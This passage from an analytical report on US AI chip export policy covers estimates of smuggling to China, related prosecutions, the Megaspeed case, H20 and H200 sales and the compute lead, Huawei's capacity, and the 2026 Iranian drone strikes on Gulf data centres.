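Epoch AI then took off about a fifth for inaccurate reports and divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light, about 25 percent:

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

The estimate of 612,000 is a little above Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for the same calculation, because its full simulation uses whole ranges instead of midpoints. The table shows how the 612,000 changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

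| Assumption | Values tried | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling that has come to light | 80% or 10% | 190,000 or 1.5 million |
| Share of the Megaspeed chips that reached China | None or all | 430,000 or 790,000 |
| Share of the Super Micro chips that reached China | Half or all | 500,000 or 720,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports | 61% or 94% | 470,000 or 720,000 |

The detection rate matters far more than any other factor, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI estimated it partly from research showing that investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and about 33 percent of corporate fraud. It argued that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

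Applying one detection rate to schemes of every size is questionable. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of the alleged compute. If only a quarter of such schemes have come to light, there should be about six more of similar size, each involving billions of dollars in orders. It is easier to believe that investigators missed hundreds of small deals. The calculation from black-market sellers, with a median of 700,000, gives some support to that view, but much of its method comes from Grunewald and Fist. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from their figure to reach its estimate of 452,000, so the three estimates are not fully independent.

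Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 90,000 H100s at $35,000 each. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this comparison does not require guessing what share of smuggling is detected.

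Researchers have directly traced far fewer shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than the price of 400 H100s. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the available records, so its total is certainly too low.

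Smugglers very likely took at least 100,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. One third is a reasonable central guess for the share of China's compute that smuggling supplied, but hawks often quote it with more confidence than the method justifies.

### The prosecutions

The Justice Department has announced six main cases since August 2025. Apart from the guilty pleas in Texas, everything in the table is an allegation.

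| Announced | Case | Alleged conduct | Value | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Los Angeles | Two Chinese nationals exported chips without licences from October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Under arrest |
| November 2025 | Florida | Four people bought and exported chips through a front company | $4 million in payments from China | Facing charges |
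| December 2025 | Texas | A network around the company Hao Global sent chips to China from October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | One man and the company pleaded guilty; two others in custody |
| March 2026 | Super Micro | Three people linked to the company diverted servers through a Southeast Asian buyer in 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | One on bail, one in custody, one a fugitive |
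| March 2026 | Thailand | Three people tried to buy 750 servers for China, starting in May 2023 | $170 million sought | Facing charges |
| October 2026 | Earthmade Computer, California | The owner sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Under arrest |

The Los Angeles figure comes from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Florida and Texas figures from FDD (2026), and the Thai case from The Daily Signal. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the US government counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, apparently these six.

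Adding up the values would be misleading, because some are for orders, some for payments and some for shipments. In the Texas case, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on the plea deal. At $35,000 each, they would be worth about $62 million, less than half of the $160 million in the charges.

The Super Micro case is by far the largest. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the defendants include a senior vice president of the company. Prosecutors allege that most of the buyer's $2.5 billion in server orders ended up in China, though they specify only $510 million in shipments, which Epoch AI dates to April and May 2025. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating with the investigation.

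In the Earthmade case, federal agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. A packing list showed they went to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say a co-conspirator soon afterwards told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. The case became public five months after Epoch AI's estimate and is an example of smuggling missing from Epoch's list. It would add only about 3 percent to the alleged total even if all $300 million had gone on H100s, and some of it paid for gaming chips (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, *5G CATS*, 2026).

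Little of this evidence shows who used the chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow, cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese army had bought Super Micro servers. The army has no reason to publish its purchases, so these small numbers are weak evidence of how many chips it has. Most of the reported demand, though, came from commercial companies.

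Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million also reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. That is more chips than the Earthmade case would amount to in H100s. Carnegie expected smuggling to spread to India, among other countries.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singaporean offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 chips, and it rented computing power in the region's data centres to Chinese companies.

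The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. This account comes from a statement the two departments issued on 16 November 2026, as summarised in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges.

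Nvidia's decision may not have stopped the deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, either from Nvidia or through other sellers. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission, but a spokesman also said the company had cut off new shipments in June 2025. Both could be true if officials allowed Nvidia to fill existing orders, but neither Nvidia nor the department has explained this in detail.

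The main evidence of diversion is that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it checked the data centres. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully to someone else. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China.

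On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, together with six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that the department also listed Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and that Apex had lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix. Alibaba called the listing an error and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Singapore and Malaysia are still looking into whether servers went somewhere other than their declared destination.

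Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that news of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive revived support in Congress for stalled export control bills. According to the article, US authorities suspect the former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

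A Chinese company could use the chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with training data, planning to build AI models on rented Nvidia chips and take the models home. Fortune (2025) wrote that the Malaysian government was checking the report. Even if the report was accurate, the engineers probably broke no export rule as the US government then applied it. The National Law Review (2026) explains that such rentals appeared lawful until November 2026, when BIS announced a stricter reading of its 2023 controls.

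Nobody has published a reliable total for this rented compute, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes it. A single foreign supplier, Megaspeed, had 86,000 chips by Nvidia's count. If Chinese customers rented all of them, and they were H100s, they could have added about 4 percent to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates China had at home. If the mix was as modern as that of the missing chips, they were equivalent to about 190,000 H100s and could have added about 10 percent.

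The New York Times reported that a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia servers, would supply a large Chinese technology company. At the prices in Epoch AI's case list, $500 million would buy roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents. Feith pointed out that Chinese companies also rent chips in the Middle East and in Virginia.

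Rented compute is less dangerous than smuggled chips in one respect, because the owner can switch it off and Washington can pressure the owner. But a customer keeps the model it has trained, which may matter more to a hawk who worries about the next two years. Smuggling is the more serious concern when the user is the Chinese military, which would be reluctant to run secret work in a foreign company's data center.

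### Are server racks easy to count?

Sacks and Nvidia have both played down the risk of smuggling by arguing that AI server racks are too big to hide and easy to count, an argument also used in the Gulf deals. Nvidia's largest product is a rack of 72 chips that weighs well over a tonne. In 2025, Nvidia said "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. After the Super Micro charges, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition" because it provides no service or support for smuggled systems.

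The claim that there is no evidence of smuggling now looks wrong. The argument about size is better, but it applies to only some of the hardware. Nvidia's chips also come in eight-chip servers, which weigh around 130 kilograms and travel as ordinary freight. The servers in the Earthmade purchase order were of this type. If Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case is right, the buyer ordered the equivalent of 10,000 such servers. Smuggling may become harder as more of the best chips come only in large racks that need liquid cooling.

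Counting chips has also proved difficult. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers. Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia staff, but the chips allegedly reached China anyway. At Megaspeed, the count revealed a large discrepancy but not where the missing chips had gone.

An inspector also needs to know how many chips a data centre should hold. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS's records show how many chips companies have shipped, not how many each data centre now holds, and that BIS does not generally require buyers to keep an inventory. Chips may also pass through several resellers, and Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows the reseller intends to divert them.

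### Would the tiered rule have stopped it?

The dates of these cases don't directly support the view that the May 2025 repeal was a mistake, though hawks often cite the cases as evidence for it. Most of the alleged schemes began between 2022 and 2024, and the $510 million of servers that prosecutors traced to China left in April and May 2025, when companies did not yet have to comply with the tiered rule. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 2024 to 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. It attributes the growth in compute to the April 2025 restriction on the H20, which pushed buyers towards the black market, and to smugglers switching to newer chips.

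The tiered rule probably would not have stopped the smaller schemes, even if it had been in force from the start. The 27 servers in the Earthmade order held 216 H100s, which would have been few enough to need no licence. The seller would have had to notify BIS first, but a notice naming a false customer might not have stopped the sale. About six front companies could have ordered all the chips in the entire scheme in a single year without exceeding their small-order limits. FDD stresses that Chinese companies operating in the United States can buy advanced chips freely, and commit an offence only when they export them without a licence. The tiers did not address this gap.

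The rule would have mattered much more for the largest buyers. The company in the Super Micro case ordered about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the cap for a whole middle-tier country. It would have needed national status, which meant disclosing its owners and customers and having its chips counted twice a year. Megaspeed would have faced the same checks. Because these two companies account for most of the alleged compute, the case for reviewing very large orders is stronger than the number of prosecutions suggests. But BIS could have required licences for such orders in Southeast Asia alone, without capping India or Poland.

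Strong evidence also supports the view that this is mainly a failure of enforcement. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. BIS also left existing powers unused. It added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision 13 months later (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had supported listing Megaspeed for months (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a quarrel with China.

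Neither more staff nor tiers would have solved that last problem, because officials who are unwilling to blacklist a company may also be willing to license its orders. But if officials do nothing, a licence requirement makes a suspicious buyer wait, whereas without one the buyer keeps receiving chips until the government acts. The government investigated Megaspeed for about two years before listing it, so a licence requirement could have kept tens of thousands of chips from the company during that time.

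Feith made the most direct case that the repeal itself did damage. Feith argued that Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy Blackwell chips for months while BIS left it unclear whether Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences. Feith asked Congress to demand a full account of what sellers shipped and to whom, which would show how many chips, if any, reached Chinese companies because of the repeal.

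## Chip sales to China and the weighing of commercial gain, July 2025 to late 2026

While investigators were tracing smuggled chips, the Trump administration twice agreed to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China legally. Because the destination of these chips is known, the two decisions show more clearly than the cases in Malaysia or the Gulf how each side weighs commercial gain against security risk.

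### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits BIS set in 2023. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about 15 percent of an H100's rate, according to IFP. But its memory is fast, so it is much better at running finished models (inference) than at training new ones.

The Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself, and in August Trump called the chip "obsolete", as Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts. Nvidia and its competitor AMD reportedly agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China.

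Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". Pottinger and his former White House colleague Liza Tobin criticized this idea in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025). They recalled that Nortel and Lucent, two Western telecoms companies, had staked their future on the Chinese market before Huawei absorbed their expertise and displaced them. They also objected that the 15 percent payment turned a security restriction into a source of income.

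In the end, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and 700,000 of the chips sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the following quarter, out of total revenue of $57 billion.

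Pottinger and Tobin overstated the danger of the reversal when they warned that people might remember it as the moment America gave up its technological advantage. In processing power, 700,000 H20s equal about 105,000 H100s, or roughly 5 percent of the compute China had at the end of 2025. The chips would have helped Chinese companies more with inference, where fast memory matters most.

### The H200 and the GAIN AI Act

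The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. It is almost six times as powerful, and has the same processing power as an H100 with more and faster memory. Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025, a month after refusing to allow a cut-down Blackwell chip. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the approval a significant change, because US policy since 2022 had been to keep as large a lead over China as possible.

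In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
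- Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which also faced a 25 percent tariff on their way through the country.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had already proposed a stricter protection for American buyers, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. The Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied Congress to leave it out of the 2025 defence bill. At a Senate hearing in early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Banks is now promoting the AI Overwatch Act, which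 would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Beijing again did more than Washington to limit sales. By mid-May 2026 the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but none had received an H200, according to Brookings. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and that another 600,000 are being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

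The figure of 600,000 comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the stored chips as sold, or the sources' figure may be too high.

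On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company expects no data-centre revenue from China in the following quarter. As of December 2026, US rules still allow H200 sales to China, but Nvidia isn't selling the chips there and Beijing has not approved large imports.

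### The commercial case

People who favour sales argue, first, that the revenue pays for research. Nvidia's sales to China were $17.1 billion in 2024, or 13 percent of its revenue, and the potential market is now much larger. In October 2026 three Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million of a weaker graphics card that Nvidia can sell without a licence, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. With such sums Nvidia can spend more on its next generation of chips. The US government also takes a share. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million.

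Their second argument concerns software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA platform, and switching to another maker's chips is slow and expensive. Epoch AI explains that CUDA is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and expose faults, which Nvidia then fixes. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, Huawei gets that feedback instead. DeepSeek once failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It designed its later V4 model to run on Huawei chips. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

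The third argument is that Huawei will backfill whatever Nvidia doesn't supply. Withholding chips would then cost American companies money without reducing China's compute, and Huawei could use its profits to improve its products. The most careful supporters of this argument look several years ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) conceded that China would not become self-sufficient in advanced chips in 2025 or 2026, but predicted that it would probably produce competitive quantities eventually. It argued that America should win the world's customers before then.

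The administration combined these arguments. Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Officials also hoped the sales would slow China's push for its own chips while newer American designs remained unavailable to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

### How hawks count the gain

Hawks reply that the money is small beside Nvidia's other business. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia could earn more than this if both governments allowed unlimited sales, but even the $18 billion of chips in Hong Kong would be worth only about two weeks' revenue at $115.8 billion a quarter. Pottinger and Tobin described the motive for the H20 sales as Nvidia's "short-term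 profit margins".

The chip shortage further reduces the commercial gain from selling to China. If American customers would buy every chip Nvidia can make, a sale to China only changes who receives the chip. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports Kress's statement that Nvidia's backlog was so large that BIS's new restrictions on foreign data centres would not change total revenue. Investors had reason to want that reassurance, since the investment bank Jefferies had forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue. But if Kress is right, Nvidia can do without its Chinese customers for now at almost no cost.

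Scarcity was also Banks's reason for putting American buyers first. The H200 and the Blackwell chips draw on the same supply of advanced memory, factory capacity and packaging. An H200 uses one processor die and six stacks of memory, while a Blackwell chip uses two dies and eight stacks. According to IFP's server figures, a Blackwell has about 2.25 times the H200's processing power on 8-bit numbers. The memory in 100 H200s would be enough for 75 Blackwells, which would have the power of about 170 H200s. If processor dies were the limit instead, the dies in 100 H200s would be enough for 50 Blackwells, with the power of about 112 H200s.

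This trade-off applies to new production. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to fill its first Chinese orders, for 40,000 to 80,000 H200s, from existing stock. Selling chips that American customers no longer want does not deprive those customers of supply. But the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, if the number is right, are too many to have been leftover stock. Nvidia must have used scarce capacity to make most of them, and at present nobody in either country can use them.

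### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Epoch AI has made detailed estimates of how much compute Huawei can supply.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2028 | About 1 million | Almost 100 million |

The last row assumes that Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to use up the stock in 2026. About half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use slower memory, and only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

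Huawei looks better by other measures. Its newest chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and memory speed matters for inference. Huawei can also link thousands of chips into one system to make up for each chip being weaker, although poor software probably wastes more of their computing power than the estimates allow. Other Chinese companies make AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic production, so including them wouldn't change the comparison much.

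By the end of October 2026, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. These prices also suggest that Huawei could not replace the missing American chips, because buyers would otherwise have had little reason to pay so much.

Backfill was therefore very limited in 2026, and memory will probably keep it limited until at least 2028. After that the forecast is much less certain. In a scenario that Epoch AI considers optimistic for China, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

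### What exports do to the compute lead

A country can use compute for research and commercial products as well as for training its next large model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, and that a company with more chips can offer better products, earn more and buy still more chips. Carnegie therefore worries much less about a sale of a few hundred thousand H200-class chips than about one of several million.

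Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute. That comes to about 14 million H100-equivalents, and the total for the United States was higher because other American owners are not counted. China had about 2 million, including smuggled chips, so the five companies alone had about seven times as much AI compute as China.

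An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. If China receives N million of them, the ratio becomes:

14 ÷ (2 + N)

If Washington withholds the chips and Huawei makes up a share b of them, the ratio is:

14 ÷ (2 + b × N)

The difference between the two is how much the sale reduces the American lead. The table gives results for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and for 2 million chips, slightly fewer than IFP expected China to buy in a year without limits. In the rows marked "scarce", American companies buy the chips that Washington withholds from China, which adds N to the 14 million.

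| Chips | Ratio if sold to China | If withheld, 0% backfill | If withheld, 50% backfill | If withheld, 100% backfill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 600,000, scarce | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 2 million | 3.5 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 2 million, scarce | 3.5 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

If China could not replace withheld H200s with domestic chips (no backfill), selling it 600,000 would cut the US lead by almost a quarter and selling 2 million would halve it. If China could replace them all (full backfill), the sales would not reduce the lead unless chips were scarce. The no-backfill case is closest to the truth for 2026, because Huawei would have had to raise its output by about two-thirds to replace even 600,000 H200s, and more than triple it to replace 2 million.

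The calculation uses compute that existed at the end of 2025, but the American total is growing quickly. If the same five companies bought 71 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have about 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. China would have about 2.9 million if it added only Huawei's production. The ratio would be about 10 to 1, or 8.6 to 1 if the chips in Hong Kong reached their buyers. On these figures, the sale would slow the growth of the American lead without reversing it.

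Hawks usually quote more dramatic numbers. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between 6.7 and about 1.2 times. The result depends on how many chips China wanted and how well American companies could use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's production figures lead to a similar result. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are 26 times Huawei's 880,000, but if 2 million of them went to China, the ratio would fall to 7.3 (21 million to 2.88 million).

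IFP's ratios change so much because they count only one year's chips and ignore those each country already owns. Leaving out existing chips is less misleading than it sounds, because Nvidia's output for 2026 alone exceeds everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025. But a reader who sees the ratio fall from 49 to 1.2 could easily conclude that China would have nearly caught up, when American companies would still own several times as much compute in total.

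AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* takes a middle position. It criticises rules that allow a chip to be sold because it is about 18 months behind the best, since enough older chips can still close the gap, and proposes limiting sales according to the American lead in compute. On end-of-2025 figures, keeping that lead at 6 to 1 would allow sales of about 330,000 H200s to China. The January 2026 rule did not tie sales to the lead. If American customers had bought 2 million H200s, for example, it would have allowed 1 million for China, enough to cut the lead to 4.7 to 1.

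### Weighing dollars against a lead

The calculation cannot show whether a sale is worthwhile, because the benefit is measured in dollars and the harm in lost security. Nvidia kept 56 percent of its revenue as net profit in the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, $18 billion of H200s would bring in about $10 billion in profit before any tariff costs. Someone who opposes the sale has to believe that a fall in the ratio from 7.0 to 5.4 would do more than $10 billion in damage.

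Amodei and Pottinger, who expected AI to surpass Nobel Prize winners by 2027, would find that judgement easy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues, like Ding and Dafoe, that countries will gain mainly by spreading AI through their economies. If so, a temporary lead in compute is worth much less, though companies still need chips to run the models they spread.

Hawks have a stronger case when chips are scarce. If Nvidia could use the same production capacity to supply American buyers at about the same profit, the United States would gain almost nothing from selling to China, and even a small security cost would justify blocking the sale. This is the hawks' best argument for 2026, but it would no longer hold if the AI boom slowed and Nvidia had unsold chips.

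### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

A static calculation also leaves out the possibility that controls make Huawei stronger in later years. If controls raised Huawei's 2030 output by only 5 percent in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, the increase would equal 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents, as much as all the H200s in Hong Kong. Each chip will probably matter less in 2030, because everyone will have more compute. Still, a modest boost to Chinese industry could cancel much of what the controls achieve now.

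Feith denies that such an effect exists. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so Feith concludes that Beijing would pursue its own AI chips in any case. Relaxing controls, in Feith's words, "would subsidize it". The history shows that Beijing doesn't need export controls to motivate it. But Chinese engineers may work faster when they have no alternative, and the move of DeepSeek's models to Huawei's chips is some evidence that they do.

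Brookings opposes expanding the controls but agrees with Feith that Beijing wants its own chip industry regardless of US export policy. It compares China's refusal of American chips to its exclusion of Visa and Mastercard from domestic payments for years while a Chinese network grew. It also argues that Washington made matters worse by banning the H20, then allowing it, and then expecting Chinese officials to trust the next offer.

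Beijing's refusals count against Lutnick's plan, because developers can't become dependent on chips that their government won't let them import. The refusals are also hard to square with the hawks' claim that the chips would be a great gift to China. Feith suggests that some officials want to force companies to use Huawei, while others hope for Blackwells or know that Chinese companies already get better chips through smuggling and rental. Chinese commentators also disagree, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp that wants the best American chips to speed up Chinese AI. Chinese companies' orders suggest that they agree with this camp, so Beijing appears to be accepting weaker AI models now in return for a stronger chip industry later.

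Legal sales would probably have done little to slow Huawei. The supply of memory limits its production more than demand does, and Beijing can reserve customers for it no matter how many American chips are available. Controls probably speed up the development of Huawei's software more than its chip production, because programmers learn the software only when they have to use it.

### What carries over to third countries

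Pottinger and Tobin favour selling advanced chips to allies and trusted partners, and Feith wants America to "export confidently" to them. Their case against sales to China therefore does not automatically apply to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

Selling a chip to Malaysia makes chips as scarce for American buyers as selling it to China does, unless an American company owns the data centre that receives it. The effect on the ratio depends on who uses the chips. If Nvidia sold 100,000 H100s directly to China, the ratio would fall from 7.0 to 6.7. If it sold them to Malaysia and smugglers took 10 percent, the ratio would fall only to 6.97. If Chinese companies rented all the chips in Malaysia from that sale, the effect would be as large as that of a direct sale for as long as the rental lasted.

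Huawei is even less able to replace American chips abroad than at home. Its executive Xu Zhijun acknowledged in 2026 that Chinese demand far exceeded supply and that Huawei could send only very small test quantities to a few countries, according to *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, a Taiwanese article by 田 on the company's plans. Huawei is nevertheless exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and has brought its next chip forward to early 2027. Until it can meet Chinese demand, each chip it exports leaves Chinese companies with one fewer. If Huawei replaced American chips in third countries, the United States would lose customers and influence, but for now its lead over China in compute would widen slightly.

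The commercial case for selling chips is much stronger in third countries than in China. Beijing can order Chinese companies to give up Nvidia's software, but buyers in India or the Gulf can usually choose for themselves and may stay with it for years. Brookings considers the Chinese market lost but the rest of the world still open, and warns that wider controls on third countries would isolate American companies. For a trusted buyer with little Chinese business, the risk of diversion may be small enough for the commercial benefit to outweigh it. The case is much weaker for a data centre that Chinese customers plan to fill, because most of the compute would go to China regardless of the data centre's location.

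## War in the Gulf and the spread of capability beyond China, 2026

Even a trusted buyer with few Chinese customers may have its data centre in a dangerous place. Before 2026, hawks who raised this risk in the Gulf worried mostly that a host government would steal or seize what was inside. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres in two Gulf states.

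### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from putting out the fires. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

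AWS divides each region into three "availability zones", so that an accident in one leaves the others running. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* reports that this time two of the three Emirati zones failed together. A second site in Bahrain suffered damage in April. On 21 July Iran attacked Bahrain again, saying that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, counts at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August, including one in Iran.

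The outage has lasted far longer than the several months Amazon predicted in April. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had moved elsewhere using backups. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report, found more than 130 services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each. AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

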